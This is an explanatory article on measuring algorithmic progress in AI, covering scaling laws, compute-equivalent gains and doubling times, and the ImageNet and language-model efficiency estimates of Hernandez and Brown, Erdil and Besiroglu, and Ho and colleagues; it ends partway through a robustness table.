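# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: compute to reach a fixed loss, and the Hutter Prize

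## What does it mean to measure algorithmic progress?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in methods that gives the same result for fewer resources, or a better result for the same resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it with computation and data as one of three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. Computation is easy to count in principle, because a chip performs a known number of operations per second. Better methods have no unit of their own and can be measured only by their effects, so researchers hold either the result or the resource spent on it constant and record how the other changes over the years.

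### Loss and compute

Most of the measurements concern neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on example data to improve the network's predictions. A language model is a network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

The loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. For text, the penalty on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Base-2 logarithms give the penalty in bits. If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the penalties are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, and the loss is 7/4 = 1.75 bits per token. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language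 Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses nats and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication, and compute is the number of FLOP that a system uses in training or in running. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip.) For the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, Kaplan and colleagues estimated about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Predicting a token takes about 2 per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much again. With N parameters and D tokens this gives

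C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for its GPT-4.

Loss falls as compute grows, fast at first and then more and more slowly, towards a floor. Over many orders of magnitude a power law describes the fall well:

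L = L0 + k · C^(-a)

Here L is the loss, C the compute and L0 the floor, and k and a are positive constants fitted to the data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model, and called the rest the reducible loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted measurements from the large set of language model training runs in the 2022 Chinchilla study. They obtained a floor of about 1.82 nats per token and an exponent a of 0.178, or 0.16 by another method of fitting. With an exponent of 0.16, doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 76 times the compute.

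The floor is the least certain part of the formula. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor and got an exponent of about 0.05. Henighan and colleagues fitted floors for images and video but could not get a meaningful one for language. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, leaving out the floor can make the estimated exponent less than half its proper value. Some estimates of progress extend an old method's curve far beyond any actual run, where a wrong exponent causes the largest errors.

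For each C, the curve also assumes the split between a bigger model and more text that gives the method its lowest loss. A run with a poor split lies above the curve. If a comparison uses that run as its baseline, the new method's measured improvement includes gains that the old method could have made with a better split.

### Fixed target and fixed budget

Researchers can measure progress by fixing a result and recording the resource needed to reach it (a fixed-target measurement), or by fixing the resource and recording the best result (a fixed-budget measurement). The sketch below shows the same improvement both ways, using an invented old method (o) with a floor of 2 nats and an exponent of 0.16, and a new method (n) that matches the old one's results with a quarter of the compute.

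```
loss
3.56 |    o
3.25 |    n          o
3.00 |               n          o
2.80 |                          n          o
2.64 |                                     n
     +--------------------------------------------
         1/16       1/4         1          4
                compute, in units of 10^18 FLOP
```

In the row for a loss of 3.00, the old method needs 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^17, a quarter as much. In the column for 10^18 FLOP, the new method lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.80, or about 7 per cent. Someone who saw only the 7 per cent figure might well think the new method was a minor refinement. The drop in loss also depends on the compute budget. It is 0.31 nats at the smallest budget shown and 0.16 at the largest, though the new method is four times as efficient at both.

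Researchers who want a rate of progress usually prefer a fixed target, mainly because scores are hard to compare. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out that accuracy, Elo ratings and cross-entropy have no common unit, and that equal gains in one unit can be very unequal achievements. Going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy, for example, is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. They also complained that machine learning papers usually report a new best score without the compute used to reach it, which fixes neither the target nor the budget. A fixed budget is easier to run as a contest, though, because all entrants work under the same limits and the judges need only compare scores. The Hutter Prize uses this design, paying for smaller compressions of a fixed Wikipedia file under limits on time and memory.

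### Compute-equivalent gain and doubling time

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the compute of an old method, called the reference algorithm, would have to grow to match a new method's performance. If the reference algorithm needs 10^18 FLOP to reach some loss and the new method needs 2.5 × 10^17, the gain is 10^18 / (2.5 × 10^17) = 4.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) starts from a fixed compute budget instead. The procedure is to train two models with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without, and then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C. In the sketch, the new method reaches 2.80 nats at 10^18 FLOP and the old one needs 4 × 10^18 FLOP to get there, so the gain is again 4.

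The two routes agree in that example only because the invented curves are a constant factor apart at every scale. For real methods, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. The paper compared transformers with the LSTM, an older type of language network, and found that the gain grew with compute. A single multiplier is then correct only for the scale at which it was measured.

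Small exponents also make compute estimates sensitive to errors in the loss. Solving the power law for compute gives C = (k / (L − L0))^(1/a). With a = 0.16, the power 1/a is 6.25, so a 1 per cent error in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 6 per cent in the compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could establish only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain on those tests above 20. On question answering, they compared Toolformer with a different model and got a smaller bound. They warned that a gain measured on one test does not carry over to a system's abilities in general.

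Gains measured over different periods become comparable as doubling times. The doubling time is the time in which efficiency doubles, which is also the time in which the compute for a fixed target halves:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(gain)

A gain of 4 over two years gives a doubling time of 2 × 0.693 / 1.386, or one year. The formula assumes steady exponential improvement between the two dates, and errors in the measured gain change the result more over short periods. If the true gain over those two years was 2, the doubling time is two years, twice the first estimate. If a measured gain of 256 over eight years is also twice the true gain, the doubling time rises only from 12 months to about 14.

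### Algorithms, chips and budgets

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown because chips deliver more FLOP per dollar and developers spend more dollars. Algorithmic progress separately increases what each FLOP can accomplish. These three factors multiply, so a developer who triples the budget, buys chips that are twice as cost-effective and adopts a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 gets the benefit of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 times the original compute. Researchers call this product effective compute. In its account of Hernandez and Brown's work, OpenAI compared the idea to adjusting money for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

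Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by a 25-fold algorithmic gain. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the same calculation for language models from 2014 to 2023. They multiplied a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute by a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain to get a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. They extrapolated the 22,000-fold figure from a fitted trend, and all the gains they observed in their data were below 10,000-fold. They also cautioned that a method developed for large models may bring little gain at small scale.

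Counting FLOP separates better algorithms from the other factors that lower the dollar cost of training. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, had fallen 10-fold by 2019. Entrants to DAWNBench, a contest that recorded the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy, cut that cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Cheaper cloud computing, better hardware and fuller use of the chips all contributed to the larger figure. The dollar figure is the relevant one for a company paying for training, but it is a poor guide to how much the methods improved.

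### Training a model and running it

A model's final training run uses compute once, while inference, or running the trained model, uses compute every time someone uses it, so the two need separate measurements. Hernandez and Brown chose training because they cared more about which systems it was possible to produce than about what those systems cost to operate. They also looked briefly at inference and found a similar rate of improvement, though from far fewer data points. ShuffleNet, an image classifier, matched one from five years earlier with one-eighteenth of the compute per image.

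By the rule of thumb above, a transformer uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token when running and 6 in training. Running a model has therefore used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, and a popular service may process many times that number. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends because it is cheaper to run. Such a model looks inefficient when measured by the training FLOP needed to reach a fixed target.

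Some improvements save training compute but increase the compute needed to run the model. On many of the tests that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, prompting a model to reason step by step improved performance as much as using more than 9 times the training compute, but each answer took about 10 times as much compute to produce. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose the best was equivalent to using more than 26 times the training compute, but took about 200 times as much compute to run. Whether either method counts as progress depends on how many answers the user needs.

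### What a fixed task leaves out

A fixed task lets us compare results from different years, as long as the test data, the pass mark and the way of counting FLOP stay the same. Hernandez and Brown could therefore measure a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to train an image classifier to the same accuracy. Tests of what the newest systems can do become outdated much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues observed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which they no longer separate a good system from a better one.

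Estimates of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the chosen performance threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that choosing an easy or a hard threshold could change Hernandez and Brown's estimated pace by around a factor of ten. Old methods can reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, so new methods seem to contribute little. When the threshold is close to the limit of what old methods can do, new methods get almost all of the credit.

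Fixed-target measurement also begins only after some system has reached the target. AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, achieved an accuracy that no earlier system had, so the 44-fold figure excludes any compute it saved over a scaled-up predecessor. Hernandez and Brown thought that such omissions probably outweigh the gains they could observe. They guessed that DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to match the Go program AlphaGo. One remedy is to fit a power law to the old method's results and extrapolate to the new result, but this brings back the problem with L0, the old method's loss floor. If L0 is above the target, no amount of compute lets the old method reach it, and the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

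## How fast did the compute to match an old image classifier fall?

Hernandez and Brown made the first direct fixed-target measurement for neural networks in 2020. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. They set it at 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy, which means the correct category had to be among the classifier's five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of images.

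### Retraining public models

Hernandez and Brown took public re-implementations of well-known classifiers, most of them example models from the software library PyTorch, and trained each from scratch with settings close to those the library suggests. For each model they noted how many epochs, or full passes through the training images, it needed to do at least as well as an AlexNet they had trained themselves. The compute is then

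compute = 3 × FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

FLOP per image is the compute needed to classify one picture, and the factor of 3 adds the backward pass. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the 3, but the totals include it. AlexNet uses 0.77 billion FLOP per image and needed 90 epochs, which comes to 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a classifier from 2019, uses 0.39 billion FLOP per image and needed 4 epochs, which comes to 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown did not train EfficientNet themselves but got the figures from its developers.

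They then kept only the models that were cheaper than everything before them. Six remain, with the dates that OpenAI gives for them:

| Model | Date | FLOP per image (billions) | Epochs to reach 79.1% | Training FLOP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11 |
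| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44 |

The compute needed to match the old classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. It therefore halved about every 15.4 months (84 × ln 2 / ln 44), which Hernandez and Brown report as 16. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period.

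The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell at an uneven rate. It halved about every 13 months up to GoogLeNet, every 23 months from there to MobileNet, and every 13 months again up to EfficientNet. Many famous models are missing from this sequence because they did not lower the compute needed. VGG-11 needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It went on to a much higher final accuracy, but this measure ignores gains beyond the target. ResNet-50 needed less compute than AlexNet but almost twice as much as GoogLeNet, an older model.

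The savings came partly from training for fewer epochs and partly from using less compute per epoch. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each took 2.6 times as much compute. ShuffleNet v2 needed 4.5 times fewer epochs, and each took 5.5 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown credited the gains to sparser connections between the parts of a network, batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network during training), residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers), automated searches for good designs, and choosing a network of the right size for the target. They admitted that their evidence for this was limited. They ran only a few experiments with individual features and otherwise relied on what each model's developers had said, and developers have an incentive to stress what is new in their work. In one experiment that isolated the effect of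 size, shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times as efficient.

### Translation, games and the public tracker

Hernandez and Brown also gathered what they could for other tasks, mostly from published compute figures.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
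| English to French translation | GNMT | Transformer (larger) | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

Each row compares just two systems. For the 61-fold gain, Hernandez and Brown divided an estimated 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq by a fifth of the transformer's 3.3 × 10^18, because the transformer's developers told them it had matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through training. The Dota figure is the weakest because the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, so part of the first system's compute went to adapting to those changes. Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota gains came from single research groups over short periods and should be treated separately from the image results. They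 also did not know whether neglected tasks would show similar gains, since all the tasks they studied had attracted heavy investment and visible progress.

To keep tracking efficiency records in public, OpenAI created *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) in April 2020. This repository on the code-sharing site GitHub (SOTA stands for "state of the art") had two target levels for ImageNet and two for translation. Outside researchers could submit more efficient models with their calculations, and entrants for the ImageNet targets could train only on ImageNet's pictures. A record from January 2025 dates the last change to 1 June 2020. In a copy from June 2025, the folder for supporting calculations contains only a placeholder, and the newest entry OpenAI lists is still EfficientNet, which was in the original paper, so the tracker never recorded any progress beyond its starting list.

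### How firm is the 44-fold figure?

The accuracy target was slightly arbitrary. The copy of AlexNet that set it gained only 0.3 percentage points in its last 28 epochs, from 78.8 to 79.1 per cent. If training had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain and a doubling time of about 17 months. The original AlexNet's published accuracy was 83.0 per cent, well above the copy's 79.1, though some of that gap may come from how each team cropped the test images.

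Training settings mattered more. Developers tune their models for the best final accuracy, so a new classifier may reach AlexNet's level by an inefficient route. Many of the models first passed the target at epoch 31, just after the standard schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth of its previous value. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline, the measured efficiency often rose 2- to 4-fold, equal to 16 to 32 months of progress at their estimated rate, while final accuracy hardly changed. They left AlexNet on its original schedule, which favours the newer models. On the other hand, their AlexNet probably started from better initial parameters than the original did, and they did no further tuning of the newer models for early accuracy. Both make the measured gain too small.

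"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" was limited to models with public code or cooperative developers, so it would miss a more efficient method that a company kept to itself. It counts only the final training run, which leaves out the automated design search that contributed to EfficientNet. Such a search can use a great deal of compute. The comparison starts with AlexNet, so it also omits AlexNet's own savings over earlier systems.

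### Fitting one curve to many models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one formula to published results for more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers, instead of retraining models to one target. They excluded re-implementations, which they considered unreliable, and models from automated design searches. Hernandez and Brown had used re-implementations for most of their chain and a model from an automated search for its last link, so the two studies are fairly independent.

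The formula predicts top-1 accuracy, which counts only the classifier's single best guess:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × t + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × t + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C is the effective compute budget and D is the effective data budget. Because accuracy is the product of the two terms, abundant compute cannot make up for too little data, or the reverse. For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61 per cent, compared with a true accuracy of about 63 per cent.

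With the numbers in C, doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of better algorithms adds 0.159, about as much as one and a half doublings, so algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling the compute about every 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of their data to test how much this result depended on which models were in the data. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

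Over seven years, a doubling time of 9 months gives a gain of about 650-fold, while the ends of that interval, 25 and 4 months, give 10-fold and 2 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies well inside the interval. Moore's law, at 24 months, is also inside it, so the data do not quite rule out algorithms improving no faster than chips, although Erdil and Besiroglu's headline result is that they improved more than twice as fast. The dataset was small and mostly from later years, and quite different parameter values fitted it nearly as well. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore assumed a constant pace and cautioned that their data could not show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

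The formula also separates two kinds of algorithmic progress. A compute-augmenting improvement reaches the same accuracy with fewer FLOP, and a data-augmenting one reaches it with fewer images. To estimate how much each factor contributed to the gain in accuracy between two models, Erdil and Besiroglu changed the year, the compute and the data one at a time and recorded the gain from each change. They averaged the results over all six possible orders, because a factor's share depends on when it changes. Economists call this average a Shapley value. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better use of compute accounted for 59.7 per cent of the gain, better use of data for 5.2 per cent, and growth in compute for the rest. For comparisons that end with the large vision transformers of the early 2020s, algorithms had a smaller share, between 30 and 44 per cent, and compute and data had a larger one.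 Epoch AI, where both researchers worked, put the overall split at roughly 45 per cent compute, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data, and said that more than 75 per cent of the algorithmic part was compute-augmenting.

The remaining quarter or less is uncertain. The yearly improvement in D is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so the fit is consistent with no data-augmenting progress. Erdil and Besiroglu counted only distinct images as data, so in their terms a model that learns in fewer epochs, or passes over the same images, saves compute. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier table, where most of EfficientNet's advantage came from needing fewer epochs, which Hernandez and Brown called data efficiency.

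### Moving the threshold

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate would depend heavily on the accuracy level they chose, but were reassured to find a doubling time of 17 months for matching ResNet-50, at 92.9 per cent top-5 accuracy, close to the 16 months for AlexNet. But the 17-month figure assumes a 10-fold gain, while the compute figures OpenAI published for the two models compared, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b1, differ by a factor of about 23. If the published figures are right and the 10-fold gain is wrong, the doubling time for matching ResNet-50 is about a year.

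Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted formula to calculate how fast the compute needed to reach various top-1 accuracies had fallen. The last column here applies the fitted values above to a 2012 method trained on as many images as AlexNet.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time of compute (months) | Compute a 2012 method would need, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 7.46 | about 50 |
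| 80% | 6.71 | about 100,000 |
| 84% | 5.35 | about 400 million |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach |

The 2012 method has an accuracy ceiling, the counterpart of a loss floor. With that many images the ceiling, σ(D), is 0.856, and the required compute rises steeply as the threshold nears that level. The larger multiples are rough, and Erdil and Besiroglu warned against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

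Nearly all of the tenfold spread in the estimated pace comes from the 88 per cent row. The best models of the time reached only about 87 per cent without extra training data. Between 60 and 84 per cent, the halving time only drops from 7.7 months to 5.4. The estimated rate is therefore fairly stable well below the frontier, but at the frontier it mostly reflects the shape of the old method's curve.

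The table also shows that at 60 per cent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula still gives a doubling time of 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. This weakens their suggestion that their rate was faster partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which understates progress. Their other explanation was that re-implementations gain from faster software libraries, making old models look better than they were. This seems unlikely to matter much, since a faster library reduces running time and both studies mainly counted operations. Erdil and Besiroglu also put AlexNet's original training run at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, about 1.8 times what Hernandez and Brown measured for their copy. With that baseline, the 44-fold gain becomes 78-fold and the doubling time about 13 months, which closes some of the gap. The rest could easily be noise, given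 the width of the interval.

The choice of measure can change the answer as much as the choice of threshold. Algorithmic progress in language models, for example, looks steady when measured by how well they predict text. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) contrasts this with context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context length grew slowly until about 2022, then rose sharply after the invention of a more efficient way to compute attention, the transformer's central operation.

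### The vision estimate since 2022

Nobody seems to have replaced either vision estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether AI research could come to accelerate itself, and still used Erdil and Besiroglu's 9 months for computer vision, with the same interval of 4 to 25 months. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress, and uncertainty about that rate affected the model's result more than all the other inputs combined. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses the older 16 months as the historical rate. It also cautions against comparing that rate with the 280-fold fall between late 2022 and late 2024 in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, because the first measures training FLOP and the second measures the cost of use.

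*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites both vision studies for a 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet. That is above both central estimates, since a doubling time of 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain per year and one of 9 months is a 2.5-fold gain. It is still well within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

Fixed-target work on images continues in speed contests, such as those for the small CIFAR-10 image set, but these are timed in seconds on one machine. Most of the research on rates of progress has moved to language models, as has Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

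## How is progress in language model training estimated from published results?

Hernandez and Brown retrained old image classifiers from a public library, but researchers have rarely retrained old language models. Estimates of how much compute a network from 2014 would need to match one from 2020 therefore have to rely on published papers. Each paper gives results for a few models at whatever size the developers could afford, and many leave out the training compute. When two papers from different years report a similar loss, the newer model usually differs in size and training text as well as in method.

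In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to hundreds of published results, as the 2022 vision study had done for image classifiers. The formula predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its publication date. The estimate of algorithmic progress is the improvement that the date accounts for after controlling for size and amount of text.

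### Perplexity and the dataset

Language model papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 8 equally likely tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so a perplexity of 8.27 is a loss of 2.11 nats per token (3.05 bits), and a perplexity of 5.59 is a loss of 1.72 nats.

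Ho and colleagues used three tests with years of published perplexity results: WikiText-2, WikiText-103 and the older Penn Treebank. The two WikiText tests consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations they ran themselves. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the perplexity, date, number of parameters and training text size that the formula needs. A little under half of the 231 were transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

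They kept at most three models from any one paper, so that a paper with a dozen similar models would not count a dozen times. They also left out models that look up stored text while running, models that learn from another model's outputs, and models designed by automated search, because they expected these to scale differently.

### A scaling law with a date in it

The starting point is the scaling law from the Chinchilla study, which splits the loss into three parts:

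L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the second term is the error that comes from having a finite model, and the third is the error that comes from having finite text. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective values that grow with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

effective N = N × e^(a × (Y − Y0))

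effective D = D × e^(b × (Y − Y0))

A model from 2020 therefore counts as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b per year, and

doubling time = ln 2 / (a + b)

The fit estimates how steeply each error term falls with scale (the exponent α or β) and how much the logarithm of that term falls each year. Dividing the yearly fall by the exponent gives the growth rate, a or b. In the preprint of March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated β at 0.040 and the yearly fall in the data term at 0.036, so b is 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90. For the parameter term, they estimated α at 0.068 and the yearly fall at 0.004, so a is about 0.06. The sum of a and b is 0.96 per year, which gives a doubling time of 0.72 years, or between 8 and 9 months.

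Almost all of the progress is in b. A growth rate of 0.90 means that each year's models needed about 40% as much text as the previous year's to reach the same data error. The fit cannot separate better text from better use of the same text, so the estimate covers both.

### Choosing among ninety versions of the formula

The formula can be set up in many ways. Each test could have its own constants or its own exponents. Progress could affect parameters, data or both, and the exponents could differ between transformers and other networks or change over the years. Ho and colleagues tried 15 such structures, each with six strengths of a penalty on extreme fitted values, for 90 versions in all. They scored each version by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the formula to all the models but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for each model.

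The preferred version, which gives each test its own A and B and shares everything else across tests, explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the held-out results. A more flexible version predicted slightly better, but it has two more parameters and gives a separate rate of progress for each test. Versions in which the exponents vary explained between 88 and 91 per cent, so the data give little reason to prefer a constant multiplier over a change in the slope of the curve.

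The preferred version also sets the floor E to zero, because Ho and colleagues could not estimate it well. Adding a floor barely changed the doubling time, but the estimated floor was close to zero, so this is a weak check on whether leaving it out distorts the exponents.

### Six, seven or eight months

The estimated doubling time changed between the preprint and the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. The table gives the medians in months, with 95 per cent intervals.

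| Version | Preferred formula | Several formulas pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) |
| Conference paper | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Later work usually quotes the figure from the preprint's preferred formula, 8 months with an interval of 5 to 14, which Ho and colleagues repeat in their web summary. The abstract of the conference paper also gives 8 months, but with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22. For the revision, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors, which shortened the median. They also pooled the best version of each structure instead of the ten best-scoring versions, which widened the interval because more kinds of formula now contribute. The wider interval represents the uncertainty better because it includes uncertainty about the formula itself. Ho and colleagues doubt its fast end and say they report it for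 transparency.

They also tested whether the rate of progress had changed by letting it differ before and after a cut-off year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was usually a little faster after the cut-off, but only the 2017 cut-off showed a large difference, and they had too little data to detect a modest difference.

### How much came from compute

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, the averaging method from the vision study, to divide the improvement between pairs of models among its causes. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, bigger models account for 50 per cent of the gain, more text for 26 per cent and better algorithms for 24 per cent. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2, a year later, algorithms account for only 5 per cent. Across all the pairs, algorithms account for 5 to 40 per cent and scaling, meaning more parameters and more text together, for 60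 to 95 per cent. The algorithmic share is smaller for later pairs. They think the most likely reason is that spending on compute began to grow faster around 2018, since the fitted pace of algorithmic progress did not fall.

These are shares of the drop in perplexity, and they depend on the fitted curve. The algorithmic share is larger when calculated from the multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain makes up about 42 per cent of the 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute.

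To measure the transformer's own contribution, they added a term that lets transformers have a proportionally lower loss than other networks of the same size, date and training text. The transformer lowered the loss by about 5.4 per cent. Because the fitted loss falls slowly as compute increases, matching that drop with older designs would take 9.6 times the compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The preprint estimated 7.2 times.

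### Where the 22,000-fold figure comes from

Later work, including that of Gundlach and colleagues, often quotes the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the headline rate of one doubling every 8 months, which would give a gain of about 93,000-fold over those 11 years. A 22,000-fold gain over the same period gives a doubling time of about 9 months.

The 22,000-fold figure covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023. The dataset begins in 2012, but Ho and colleagues started the extrapolation in 2014 because their earliest model with known training compute dates from that year. They used the pooled doubling time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 doublings over nine years, or about 21,600-fold. The preprint also gives 22,000, although its pooled median of 7.8 months would produce only about 15,000.

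The gap between those two numbers is small compared with the uncertainty. The conference paper's central estimate gives a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but its 90 per cent interval runs from 28-fold at the slow end (22.5 months) to about 10^19-fold at the fast end (1.7 months).

Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, without the formula. They took an older model, found later ones that reached about the same perplexity, and measured how fast the compute had fallen. It halved every 11.7 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and every 16.6 months for models at the level of ALiBi, a transformer variant. Over nine years, these rates would give gains of roughly 600-fold and 90-fold. Both series cover only a few years and few models, and the preprint's estimate was 5.9 months with GPT-2 as the reference. They preferred the regression because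 the direct comparison is sensitive to the choice of reference. Still, the direct comparisons in the final paper all show slower progress than its central estimate.

### Small tests and changing habits

The benchmark texts are small by modern standards, and early developers often trained on nothing else. Some passed over the same text between 100 and 1,000 times, so it is unclear whether D should include the repeats. The preferred fit counts only distinct text, as the vision study did. When Ho and colleagues counted every token a model had processed, including repeats, the median fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass for papers that did not state the number, it fell to 1.7 months, and the interval became so wide that the fit no longer showed significant progress. They distrust both results because repeated passes bring diminishing returns. When they allowed for this and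 kept the single-pass assumption, the median was 5.8 months, close to the preferred fit's 6.1.

Test text can also leak into training data, and a model that has already seen the test will have a low perplexity whatever its method. Ho and colleagues sorted their models and found that about 85 per cent had learned from a benchmark's training text but not its test text. About 2 per cent had seen neither, and the remaining 13 per cent or so had seen both. They refitted the formula to the 85 per cent, and this and their other checks gave similar results:

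| Change to the preferred fit | Doubling time in months (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
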